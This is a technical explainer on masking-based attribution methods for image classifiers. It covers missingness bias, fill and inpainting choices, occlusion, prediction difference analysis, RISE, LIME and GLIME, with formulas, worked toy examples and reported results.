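The main comparison changed both the network and the way of removing squares, so it does not show that masking suits transformers but not convolutional networks. When Jain and colleagues blackened squares for the transformer as well, it still showed much less bias than the ResNet, although deletion worked better. Training also affects how well a network handles masking. Their ResNet had learned from pictures altered only by cropping and flipping. Blücher and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that alters pictures much more heavily, and it confidently predicted the correct class even when flat colour covered much of the image.

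Transformers can also have this problem. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a vision transformer that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". When they blackened irrelevant parts of the scan, the label switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

Their measure of the bias, which follows Jain and colleagues, compares how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on ordinary images:

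bias = Σ_c q′_c · log(q′_c / q_c)

Here q_c is the share of ordinary images that the classifier assigns to class c, and q′_c is the share of masked ones. If a classifier labels half of the ordinary scans and 90 percent of the masked ones "healthy", the bias is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37. The measure uses only these shares, so it misses errors that cancel out. For example, the bias would be zero if the classifier split the ordinary scans evenly between the two labels and masking swapped the label on every scan.

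Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves differently on masked images and so misleads methods that rely on them.

### Changing the classifier instead of the fill

One reply to the objection is to train the classifier on masked images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet with half of the squares blackened. Afterwards, LIME's explanations for it were clearly better than random ones. But the retrained network is a different network, and a map of what it relies on may not hold for the original. Retraining suits a developer who will deploy the retrained network anyway, and it is no help to someone examining a finished product. (Researchers also retrain networks to test explanations, which is a separate use.)

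Vision transformers allow a more direct solution. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens. To hide a segment, the method deletes its tokens after this step, and the remaining tokens keep their positions. If a segment covers only part of a square, Jain and colleagues drop the whole token, which removes slightly more of the image than the segment itself.

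Deleting tokens requires no filling, but the network was not trained on incomplete sets of tokens. Jain and colleagues checked whether this mattered by training a second transformer with half of its tokens missing. It behaved much like the first, which is good evidence that deletion did not disrupt the original transformer. The method requires access to the network's internals, so it loses the advantage of working on any classifier.

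Making a transformer ignore hidden squares also does not always work. Sridhar and colleagues did this by masking attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information. On one of their three collections of medical images, this lowered the bias only from 0.170 to 0.150, while filling the squares with the mean colour lowered it to 0.097.

The paper's own method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs. It applies a linear formula, Wz + b, to the logits z, with W and b chosen so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the full one. On the same collection, the bias fell to 0.009. Retraining did better on the brain scans, but MCal takes far less computation.

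A low bias is weaker evidence here than it looks, because MCal is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour. Its only input is the logits, so it cannot restore what the mask removed, but it can lower the bias by learning to return each class about as often as before. Sridhar and colleagues also report more relevant evidence, which is that LIME and SHAP rankings on the brain scans were better after the correction. As with retraining, the explanation then applies to the corrected classifier.

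### The R-OMS score

Blücher and colleagues propose a score for comparing fills on a given classifier, called R-OMS, for reference-out-of-model-scope. They take the class predicted for the original image, hide segments one by one in random order, and record the probability of that class at each step. The score is the average of these probabilities over all steps and many random orders. If the probability goes 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 as the hidden share rises from none to all, the score is 0.40. A fill that gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 scores 0.58, and they would consider it more reliable.

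It is important to measure the probability of the original class. If patches from a picture of a duck fill the gaps in a picture of a dog, the network may assign a very high probability to "duck". Its highest probability would then look normal even though the probability of "dog" had collapsed.

The researchers measured how much the score varied with each choice in the procedure, using a standard ResNet-50 except when comparing models. The figures are interquartile ranges, the spread of the middle half of the results.

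| Choice | Spread in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Filling method | 0.188 |
| Number of segments | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of segments | 0.037 |

The filling method mattered most, by a wide margin. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, consistently scored highest. On a vision transformer, their scores were close to those from deleting tokens, although the two techniques have little in common. Patches from training images scored low. Each patch is realistic in itself but doesn't match the rest of the picture.

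How well a fill works also depends on the segments. Simple fills, such as the mean colour, scored higher with large segments, while inpainting scored higher with small ones, since a small gap is easier to fill convincingly. Outlines from Segment Anything raised the scores of simple fills and lowered those of inpainting. Blücher and colleagues conclude that such outlines are generally not worth using to make the fill more reliable.

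However, a high R-OMS score does not show that the fill removed anything. A fill that put the original pixels back would get the highest score, because the prediction would never change. Simple fills probably gain from Segment Anything's outlines for a related reason, since a grey patch shaped like a dog still suggests a dog. Agarwal and Nguyen's bird test has the opposite weakness, because it rewards any fill that stops the network from recognizing the bird, even one that does so by confusing the network. A good fill should do well on both tests, so the network should still predict the class when random segments are replaced, but not when the object is.

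### Inpainting inside LIME

Agarwal and Nguyen put an inpainting network called DeepFill into LIME and named the result LIME-G. The gains on ImageNet were modest. The deletion score improved from 0.136 to 0.117, and the share of maps that failed to locate the object fell from 28.1 to 26.6 percent, although this measure mostly reflects plausibility. Maps from runs with different random masks also agreed more closely, with their rank correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.67 with 50 segments and from 0.16 to 0.38 with 150.

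Agarwal and Nguyen report in *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, the supplement to their paper, that LIME-G was more stable than LIME mainly on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, and less stable on birds and medium-sized objects. In the examples where it did worse, the inpainted images kept a high probability whichever segments were missing. This leaves little variation from which to estimate LIME's coefficients, the same difficulty that arises when grey images all score near zero.

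Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainting network, and called their version LILI. The better inpainting created a new problem, because Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, often leaves thin slivers of an object just outside its segment. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa used these slivers to reconstruct the masked fruit.

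LILI therefore enlarges each segment by m pixels before inpainting. It traces the segment's outline, adds a small square around each point, and stores the enlarged mask. For each masked copy, it joins the enlarged masks of all hidden segments and uses LaMa to fill the combined area. With an expansion of 8 pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

Lindl and colleagues compared the three versions on an InceptionV3 network.

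| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (FID, lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric, best expansion (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.744 | −1.816 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

FID compares the features that a network extracts from two sets of images. By this measure, LILI's masked images were by far the closest to the real images, which in this test were the unmasked originals. An inpainter that restored every masked object would get an almost perfect score, so FID cannot show that the evidence is gone.

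The saliency metric crops the image to the region the map highlights, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. The score is log(a) − log(p), where a is the crop's share of the image, with a minimum of 0.05, and p is the probability of the class. LILI's lead over LIME is 0.19, which for crops of equal size means a probability about a fifth higher. This lead is small compared with the variation among the 100 test images, where the middle half of the scores spanned more than one point. Enlarging the masks by 3 pixels improved LILI's score by only 0.05, and enlarging them by 5 or 8 pixels made it worse than leaving them unchanged.

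Ordinary LIME was the most stable, contrary to what Agarwal and Nguyen found. The two tests used different fills for ordinary LIME (grey in 2019, the segment mean in 2026) and different measures of agreement, so their results may not conflict. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting adds variation because the content painted into a segment depends on which other segments are hidden. On current evidence, LILI gives more realistic images and perhaps slightly better maps, but takes nearly three times as long to run.

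### When the fill resembles what it hides

If a grey segment is filled with grey, the picture and the score hardly change, so the segment gets an attribution near zero even if the prediction depends entirely on it. Filling with the segment's mean colour always causes this problem for a segment of a single colour, because the fill is identical to the segment. Lindl and colleagues tried eight constant fills, including black and several averages from the image and its borders, on a picture of a band-aid. None of them led LIME to rank the band-aid first, whereas LILI did.

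Rerunning the method with a contrasting colour reveals some of these cases. A segment that scores zero with grey and 0.4 with black affects the output, although part of the 0.4 may come from the black fill itself.

An inpainter that paints the object back causes the same false zero. The probability stays high, so the map suggests that the classifier did not need the rose hips. Enlarging the mask helps if the inpainter reconstructed the object from a sliver left at the edge, but the inpainter can also use a legitimate part of the picture, such as a dog's body that implies a head. Enlarging the mask to cover that part would hide neighbouring segments, and the attribution would no longer belong to one segment.

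Conditional replacement should paint a masked head back in, because a visible body makes a head likely. This is an error only if the goal is to learn whether the classifier used the head. More realistic inpainting will not solve this problem, since a better inpainter is also better at reconstructing the masked segment.

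## Scoring segments by single and random removal

The simplest way to score segments is to hide them one at a time. RISE instead hides about half of the image at random, thousands of times, and averages the results.

### Occlusion

Occlusion hides segment i, leaves everything else in view and records how far the score falls:

a_i = f(x) − f(x_{D∖i})

Here D is the set of all d segments, and D∖i is the same set without segment i. The rule needs d + 1 runs of the classifier, one for the original image and one with each segment removed, so a grid of 49 squares takes 50 runs.

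Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the procedure in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether a network recognizes an object or only its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the network predicted "pomeranian" at most positions, but "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and not the ball. In a picture of a car, the lettering produced the strongest response in the network's last convolutional layer, but covering a wheel lowered the class probability most, so a strong response inside the network is a poor guide to what the output depends on.

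A sliding square needs more runs than a fixed grid because its positions overlap. Petsiuk and colleagues tested a square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, this gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in total.

### Prediction difference analysis

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed prediction difference analysis in 2008. It also removes one part at a time, but it tries several replacements and averages the classifier's outputs:

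p(c | x without i) = Σ_v p(v | rest of x) · p(c | x with v in place of segment i)

The sum runs over the possible contents v of the segment, weighted as in conditional replacement. The attribution is then either the fall in probability or the weight of evidence, which is the fall in log-odds to base 2:

WE_i = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without i), with odds = p / (1 − p)

The drop in probability and the weight of evidence rank the segments of an image in the same order, because both scores are higher the lower the probability is without the segment. The sizes of the scores differ because the weight of evidence magnifies changes near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 in one image scores 3.5 bits and a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 in another scores only 0.5 bits, although the probability drops by 0.09 both times.

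Nobody can sum over every possible content of an image patch, so Zintgraf and colleagues sample a few:

1. Slide a window of 10 by 10 pixels over the image, one pixel at a time.
2. At each position, draw ten fills from a normal distribution that depends on the pixels just around the window.
3. Average the ten class probabilities and compute the weight of evidence.
4. Give each pixel the average over all the windows that contain it.

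A 224-pixel image has 215 × 215 window positions. With ten fills for each position, the method runs the classifier about 462,000 times, which is why it took up to 70 minutes per image.

In *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, Wei, Chang and colleagues replaced the sliding window with 200 SLIC superpixels. They filled each superpixel with a single colour drawn at random from the whole image, in proportion to how common each colour was. Ten draws per superpixel made 2,000 runs, and an explanation took about 3 minutes, compared with about 30 for the sliding window. For a photograph of a macaw, the map showed the long tail as evidence for "macaw" and the body as evidence against it. One weakness is that a superpixel can be filled with its own colour. In a picture dominated by one colour, this will often happen to superpixels of that colour, and their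 attributions will be too close to zero.

### RISE

RISE gives each segment the average score over random masks in which that segment is visible:

a_i = average of f(x_S) over random visible sets S that contain i

An exact average would need all 2^d masks. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw N random masks, with an even chance of hiding or showing each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, and estimate the score of a pixel u as

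a(u) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k) · M_k(u)

M_k(u) is the value of mask k at pixel u, and E[M] is the average value of a mask, here 0.5. The experiments used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

The formula divides by the expected number of masks that show the pixel, not the actual number, which adds some noise. Suppose the classifier returned 0.5 for all 50 masked images. A pixel visible in 30 of them would score 0.6, and one visible in 20 would score 0.4. With thousands of masks, these differences shrink to a percent or two.

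The same paper introduced the deletion and insertion scores, and RISE did better than the sliding square on both. On ResNet-50, RISE's deletion score was 0.108 against 0.142, and its insertion score was 0.727 against 0.662. But RISE ran the classifier about 18 times as often, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scoring rule.

### Smooth masks and scores for single pixels

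RISE can score single pixels because its masks have soft edges and vary in position. It enlarges each 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells, and then crops a 224 by 224 pixel area at a random position. A pixel near the edge of a hidden cell is dimmed rather than removed, and each mask counts towards a pixel's score in proportion to how visible that pixel remained. Because the grid shifts between masks, two pixels that share a cell in one mask can fall into different cells in another.

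Pihlgren and Främling extended pixel scores to other rules and to irregular segments. They soften the edges with a Gaussian blur, which works on SLIC superpixels as well as on grids, and then compute

a(u) = Σ_s a_s · m_s(u) / Σ_s m_s(u)

where a_s is the attribution of segment s and m_s(u) is how strongly the mask for that segment hides pixel u. If a pixel is hidden at strength 0.5 by a segment that scored 0.4, and at strength 0.25 by a neighbour that scored 0.1, it gets 0.3.

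Pixel scores improved the average result in every combination of segmentation and scoring rule that Pihlgren and Främling tested. With the RISE rule on a grid, symmetric relevance gain (SRG), a measure of faithfulness, rose from 15.9 to 17.6 percent. However, the pixel scores only smooth the segment scores. Pihlgren and Främling left out the random shifts, so their pixel maps contain no measurements at a finer scale than the segments.

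Cell size still limits the detail in RISE maps. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave stable but coarse maps, while grids with more than 12 gave noisy maps unless he used over 10,000 masks. Some settings also waste runs on masks that hide the whole image. With a 3 by 3 grid and a 10 percent chance of showing each cell, 39 percent of masks do this. Sakowicz excluded such masks and replaced the squares with irregular polygons, which modestly improved deletion and insertion scores.

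*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, describes the maps produced with soft masks as "smooth, noise-free". "Smooth" is fair, but Petsiuk and colleagues themselves published examples with noise remaining in the background, which they attributed partly to the limited number of masks.

### Two test classifiers

Two invented classifiers, each given an image with three segments, show how the scoring rules differ. EITHER returns 0.9 if segment 1 or segment 2 is visible, and otherwise 0. ALL returns 0.8 if all three segments are visible, and otherwise 0. Three segments have only eight possible masks, so every score can be computed exactly.

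| Visible segments | EITHER | ALL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Occlusion compares the last row with the three rows above it. For EITHER, the score is 0.9 in all four rows, so every segment gets 0. For ALL, hiding any segment lowers the score from 0.8 to 0, so every segment gets 0.8.

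RISE scores a segment by averaging the outputs in the four rows where it is visible. For EITHER, those outputs are all 0.9 for segments 1 and 2, so each scores 0.9. Segment 3 scores (0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.675. For ALL, only one of the four rows has a nonzero output, so each segment scores 0.8 / 4 = 0.2.

| Rule | EITHER, segments 1, 2, 3 | ALL, segments 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
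| RISE | 0.9, 0.9, 0.675 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Average when visible minus average when hidden | 0.45, 0.45, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Score when shown alone | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

### Redundant and joint evidence

Occlusion gives segments 1 and 2 of EITHER the same score as a segment the classifier ignores, because when one is removed, the other is still sufficient. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, found the same problem in real networks. They removed one zebra's head, or parts of the body, from separate copies of a photograph of two zebras. None of these removals changed the probability of "zebra" by as much as 0.01 in any of five networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet. Using logits did not always help, so the softmax was not the only cause. The test used a single picture and old networks, but photographs often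 contain more than one sufficient clue.

With ALL, by contrast, occlusion gives each segment full credit for an effect that needs all three, so the attributions add up to 2.4, three times the score they are supposed to explain. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) describes single removal as measuring a feature's full individual effect, which includes every interaction the feature takes part in. Each 0.8 correctly measures the effect of removing that segment alone, but the three numbers are misleading if read as shares of the prediction.

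To fix this, Gu and Tresp measure each patch by itself. They compute how far the score falls when only that patch remains, and divide the fall equally among the missing patches. The segments in EITHER then get 0.45, 0.45 and 0, which correctly identifies the ignored segment. The method has trouble when the classifier needs several segments together. If the image for ALL had a fourth segment that the classifier ignored, no segment would produce any score by itself, and all four would get 0.8.

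Hiding several segments together is another way to find redundant evidence. Wei and colleagues let the user select two to four superpixels and remove them as a group. Removing segments 1 and 2 together would show that EITHER depends on them. But the user has to suspect the right group first, because 200 superpixels form 19,900 pairs, too many to try by hand. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, perturb all subsets of the features to account for redundancies and interactions, which leads to Shapley values.

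RISE also hides segments in combination, and it ranks EITHER's segments correctly. But the segment that has no effect on EITHER scores 0.675, more than three times the 0.2 for a segment that ALL requires. Only the order of RISE scores within one map is informative, and a high score is not evidence that a segment matters. The 0.675 equals EITHER's average over all eight masks, because when a segment has no effect, averaging over only the masks that show it gives the same result.

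Subtracting the average score with the segment hidden removes this offset, as the third row of the table shows. Covert and colleagues point out that game theorists call this difference the Banzhaf value, and that RISE computes only its first term, the average score with the segment visible.

Random masks can also miss joint evidence that spans many segments. Suppose a classifier returns 0.8 when ten particular cells of a 7 by 7 grid are all visible, and zero otherwise. A random mask shows all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the classifier would return a non-zero score for only about eight of RISE's 8,000 masks. The exact scores would be 0.0016 for the ten cells and 0.0008 for the others, but estimates based on so few non-zero outputs would be very noisy. Occlusion would find the ten cells in 50 runs.

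### When the rules give the same ranking

Pihlgren and Främling generalized prediction difference analysis to masks that hide several segments. Their version subtracts the average score with segment i hidden, H_i, from the original score f(x). RISE uses the average score with the segment visible, V_i. If each segment is visible with the same probability p, independently of the others, the average over all masks is

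μ = p · V_i + (1 − p) · H_i

Rearranging this gives both attributions in terms of the difference V_i − H_i:

RISE: V_i = μ + (1 − p)(V_i − H_i)

Prediction difference: f(x) − H_i = f(x) − μ + p(V_i − H_i)

Since μ and f(x) are the same for every segment, both rules rank the segments by V_i − H_i. For EITHER, the generalized prediction differences are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.225, which rank the segments in the same order as RISE's scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.675.

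The rankings also agree when RISE uses only the original image and the copies with one segment hidden. Its average for segment i then leaves out only the output with segment i hidden. The lower that output, the higher the average of the rest, so RISE ranks the segments in the same order as occlusion. It would therefore also fail on EITHER, giving all three segments the same score, as occlusion does.

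Occlusion and RISE with all masks can disagree, as EITHER shows. They always agree if the segments' effects on the score are additive, because hiding a segment then lowers the score by the same amount whichever other segments are visible.

With a limited number of masks, the agreement depends on which masks are used. In Pihlgren and Främling's tests, prediction difference and RISE had the same average SRG to one decimal place with 50, 400 or several thousand random masks. Their scores differed when the masks followed a fixed order, starting with those that hide or show almost everything. With 400 masks in that order, prediction difference scored 9.0 percent and RISE 15.0. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that prediction difference is less stable with few samples, but the equal results on random masks suggest that the fixed order caused the difference. That order stops partway through the pairs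 of segments, so some segments are probably hidden far more often than others.

The choice of masks affected the score more than the choice between these two rules. Both rules scored 13.3 percent when the masks hid one segment at a time, 14.9 percent when they showed only one at a time, and 25.6 percent with thousands of random masks.

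## LIME: a linear model fitted to masked images

LIME also runs the classifier on randomly masked copies of a picture. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from the list of visible segments, instead of averaging the scores segment by segment as RISE does. The model's coefficients are the attributions. Researchers call the linear model a surrogate because it stands in for the classifier.

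### The default procedure

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the image version with its default settings.

1. Quickshift divides the picture into segments, typically between 60 and 100.
2. LIME makes 1,000 masked copies. For each copy it flips a fair coin for every segment, and it fills the hidden segments with their mean colour.
3. The classifier scores every copy.
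4. Each copy gets a weight, which is higher the more of the picture is still visible.
5. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, estimates one coefficient per segment.
6. The display highlights the five segments with the largest positive coefficients.

Let z_ki be 1 if copy k shows segment i and 0 if it doesn't, let S_k be the visible set of copy k, and let w_k be its weight. The fit chooses an intercept b and attributions a_i that minimize

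Σ_k w_k · (f(x_{S_k}) − b − Σ_i a_i z_ki)² + λ · Σ_i a_i²

The default penalty λ is 1. With 1,000 copies and typical weights of about 0.5, it shrinks the coefficients by less than 1 percent, so Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis.

Other programs use the name LIME with different settings. DEEL-AI's *Lime* makes 150 copies by default, fewer than two per coefficient for a picture with 100 segments, and doubles the penalty. DIANNA's *lime_image* makes 5,000 copies and sets the width that controls the weights to 25, a hundred times the original value. A paper that reports results for "LIME" without listing the settings therefore leaves much of the method unspecified.

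### How local the fit is

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Local" means that the surrogate should describe the classifier's behaviour on pictures close to the original, and the weights are meant to ensure this. The default distance between a mask and the mask that shows everything is the cosine distance, which here equals 1 − √v, where v is the share of segments still visible. The weight is then

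w = exp(−(1 − √v)² / (2 · 0.25²))

with 0.25 as the default width. For a picture with 100 segments, this gives the following weights.

| Segments hidden | Weight | Expected number among 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | practically 0 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 80 |
| 60 | 0.34 | 11 |
| 90 | 0.02 | practically 0 |

About 96 percent of the copies hide between 40 and 60 segments, and within that range the largest weight is only twice the smallest. Copies that hide ten segments would get more weight, but they almost never occur. Among 1,000 copies, the one closest to the original usually still hides about a third of the segments. Weighting the copies lowers the average number of hidden segments from 50 to about 49.

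The default fit is therefore barely local. It describes how a segment affects the score when about half of the other segments are hidden. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) make the same point and add that LIME matches its usual description only when there are very few segments. With ten segments, for example, about 5 percent of the copies hide two or fewer.

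Euclidean distance has the opposite effect. The survey by Knab and colleagues gives it as the standard choice, although the image program uses cosine distance by default. With the same width of 0.25, the survey's formula gives a copy with one hidden segment a weight of about one ten-millionth, and a copy with ten of 20 segments hidden a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The fit would then depend almost entirely on the original picture.

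### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. These values depend on the classifier, the picture, its segments, the fill and the width. The general formula is complicated, but for a very large width, which makes all the weights equal, it reduces to

a_j = 2 · (E[f given that segment j is visible] − E[f])

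E stands for the average over all masks. Because each segment is visible in half of the masks, this equals the average score with segment j visible minus the average with it hidden, which is again the Banzhaf value. Unweighted LIME and RISE therefore rank segments identically in the limit of many masked copies, if they use the same segments, fill and coin-flip masks. With a limited number of copies, regression has an advantage over plain averages because it adjusts for segments that happened to be visible together unusually often.

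For the two invented classifiers, the fit can use all eight masks, so it needs no random sampling. The default weights do matter here because, with only three segments, some masked images are close to the original.

| Fit (without the ridge penalty) | EITHER, segments 1, 2, 3 | ALL, segments 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.45, 0.45, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Default weights | 0.21, 0.21, −0.01 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 |

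The default weights move both results towards the occlusion results, which are 0 and 0.8. With 100 segments, the weights would make much less difference. The third segment of EITHER gets a slightly negative coefficient even though the classifier doesn't use it, because a weighted linear fit to a nonlinear function can spread part of the error onto other segments.

The limit is also additive, so if a classifier's score is the sum of two other scores, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs, provided the segments and the fill are the same. A model that averages EITHER and ALL would get 0.325, 0.325 and 0.1 from the unweighted fit. Likewise, if an ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, its coefficients are the averages of theirs. This does not hold for an ensemble that averages the logits and then applies the softmax.

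### Shapes split between segments

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out the coefficients for a detector that returns 1 when every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If hidden segments turn black and the whole shape lies in one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans p segments and the width is large, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). They checked the formula on a handwritten digit with five runs of 1,000 copies, and the results matched.

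ALL works the same way with p = 3, except that it returns 0.8 instead of 1, so the table shows 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. The halving occurs because a segment can raise the score only when the other p − 1 segments are all visible, and each additional segment halves the chance of that. A shape spread over ten segments would give each about 0.002.

This happens no matter how unevenly the boundary divides the shape. If a single pixel of the shape falls into a neighbouring segment, the main segment's coefficient drops from 1 to about 0.5 and the neighbour also gets about 0.5, even though the classifier and the evidence it uses are unchanged. A real network would rarely depend on one pixel so completely, but the example shows why coefficients from different segmentations are hard to compare.

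For a linear classifier, LIME's coefficient for a segment is the same at any kernel width. It exactly equals the sum, over the segment's pixels, of the classifier's weight for each pixel times the difference between the pixel and its fill. LIME with its default fill therefore gives a segment a coefficient of exactly zero if the classifier responds only to the segment's average brightness.

Garreau and Mardaoui used the linear case to connect LIME with Integrated Gradients. A linear function can approximate a smooth classifier between the original picture and the fully masked one, with the average gradient along that path as its coefficients. LIME's coefficient for a segment should then be close to the sum of the Integrated Gradients inside it. They tested this on 1,000 pictures per network by comparing the top five segments from each method. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index,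 which is the number of segments on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means the lists contain the same segments.

| Network | Pictures | Jaccard index, top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

An index of 0.35 means that the lists typically share two or three of their five segments. Random lists would score about 0.05 on the ImageNet pictures, so the overlap is more than chance, but it shrinks as networks become more complex. The approximation needs only 20 gradients, compared with LIME's 1,000 runs, so it is attractive when gradients are available. It fails completely for a random forest, whose output changes in steps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

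### Why repeated runs disagree

The limit assumes infinitely many copies, but LIME uses 1,000. Garreau and Mardaoui give a number of copies that is enough to bring the coefficients close to their limit. This number grows in proportion to d⁷ · e^(4/width²), where d is the number of segments. With 100 segments and the default width, the product is about 6 × 10⁴¹, before the factors for the desired precision. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the coefficients are close to their limit at the default settings, although far fewer copies than the theorem requires may be enough.

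In an unweighted fit with n copies, the standard error of a coefficient is about 2s / √n, where s is the typical error of the linear model's predictions, so halving it takes four times as many copies. If s is 0.2, 1,000 copies give a standard error of about 0.013. But if 100 segments share a score of 0.9, their average coefficient is 0.009. The few segments with large effects will then be stable, but the order of the rest will change from run to run.

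Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *BayLIME* that a 20-second limit per explanation left time for only about 100 copies on their computer. With that many copies, three runs for a photograph that InceptionV3 labelled "Bernese mountain dog" gave noticeably different maps. Nearly all of the time goes into running the classifier, so speeding up the other steps would save little.

Noise distorts the explanation more when the scores vary little. Rashid and colleagues explained a picture that ResNet-50 classified as a hyena with a probability of 99.46 percent, using 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments. As the number of segments grew, the scores of the masked copies covered less of the range between zero and the original score. The coefficients became small and nearly equal, and the map no longer highlighted any particular part of the picture. This may be because almost every copy hides a little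 of every part of the picture when there are many small segments, whereas some copies happen to leave the deciding part intact when there are a few large ones.

How much the runs disagree depends heavily on LIME's settings. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet pictures. Even with more than 2,000 masked copies, the lists of the top 20 segments had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4, so two lists shared roughly 11 segments. The figure is probably this low mainly because they used Euclidean distance, which makes nearly all the weights almost zero. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero. In the same test, LIME was more stable without any weights. A list of 20 segments also includes many with small coefficients, whose order is largely chance. The 0.4 figure therefore fairly describes LIME with Euclidean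 weights, but not the program's default.

Quickshift also uses random numbers, so it can add variation of its own. Tan and colleagues fixed its seed so that every run had the same segments. Someone who reruns the whole program without fixing the seed may see additional disagreement.

### Stratified sampling

Rashid and colleagues tried to fix the flat scores by changing how many segments each copy hides. For every copy, their program first draws a number q between 0 and 1 and then shows each segment with probability q. All numbers of visible segments become equally likely, so the sample includes copies that are nearly complete and copies that are nearly empty. To keep LIME's limit unchanged, they multiply each weight by

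(d + 1) · C(d, m) / 2^d

where m is the number of visible segments and C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose them.

On 150 ImageNet pictures, the scores covered a much wider range than before. The coefficients varied more from segment to segment, and the surrogate's R² was higher on average. For the hyena, the map highlighted the same area with 50 segments as with 200.

However, the correction removes most of what the new copies add. With 100 segments, it multiplies the weight of a copy that hides 50 by about 8 and the weight of one that hides ten by about 10⁻¹⁵, so the nearly complete copies have no influence on the fit. The remaining weight is so concentrated that 1,000 stratified copies carry about as much information as 175 ordinary ones. Having effectively fewer copies makes the coefficients vary more, and it lets 100 coefficients fit the data more closely, which raises R². Both reported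 gains could therefore be partly artificial. Rashid and colleagues did not report agreement between individual runs, which would help to show whether they are. Without the correction, the nearly complete copies would influence the fit, but the result would no longer estimate the same coefficients as LIME.

### GLIME

Tan and colleagues remove the weights altogether. If the method wants copies with few hidden segments to count for more, it can draw such copies more often and give every copy the same weight. In their version GLIME-Binomial, each segment is visible with probability

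1 / (1 + e^(−1/width²))

As the number of masked copies grows, GLIME-Binomial converges to the same explanation as LIME with Euclidean weights, but it gives no copy a negligible weight. The GLIME paper proves that a much smaller number of copies is sufficient for GLIME-Binomial than the number it derives for LIME, and concludes that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster. Comparing two sufficient numbers cannot prove this, but the paper's experiments also suggest faster convergence.

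The measured gains are large at narrow widths. In one test with 1,024 copies, the average Jaccard index of the top 20 segments was 0.998 at a width of 0.25, 0.772 at 0.5, 0.725 at 1 and 0.661 at 5. But at a width of 0.25, the formula hides a segment only about once in nine million draws. If the program followed it exactly, almost every copy would be the original picture, and the runs would agree because there would be almost no hidden segments whose effect could be measured. At a width of 1, the agreement is lower but more informative, because the formula hides 27 percent of the segments.

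With LIME's default cosine distance, moving the weights into the sampling would change very little. It would amount to hiding 49 percent of the segments instead of 50.

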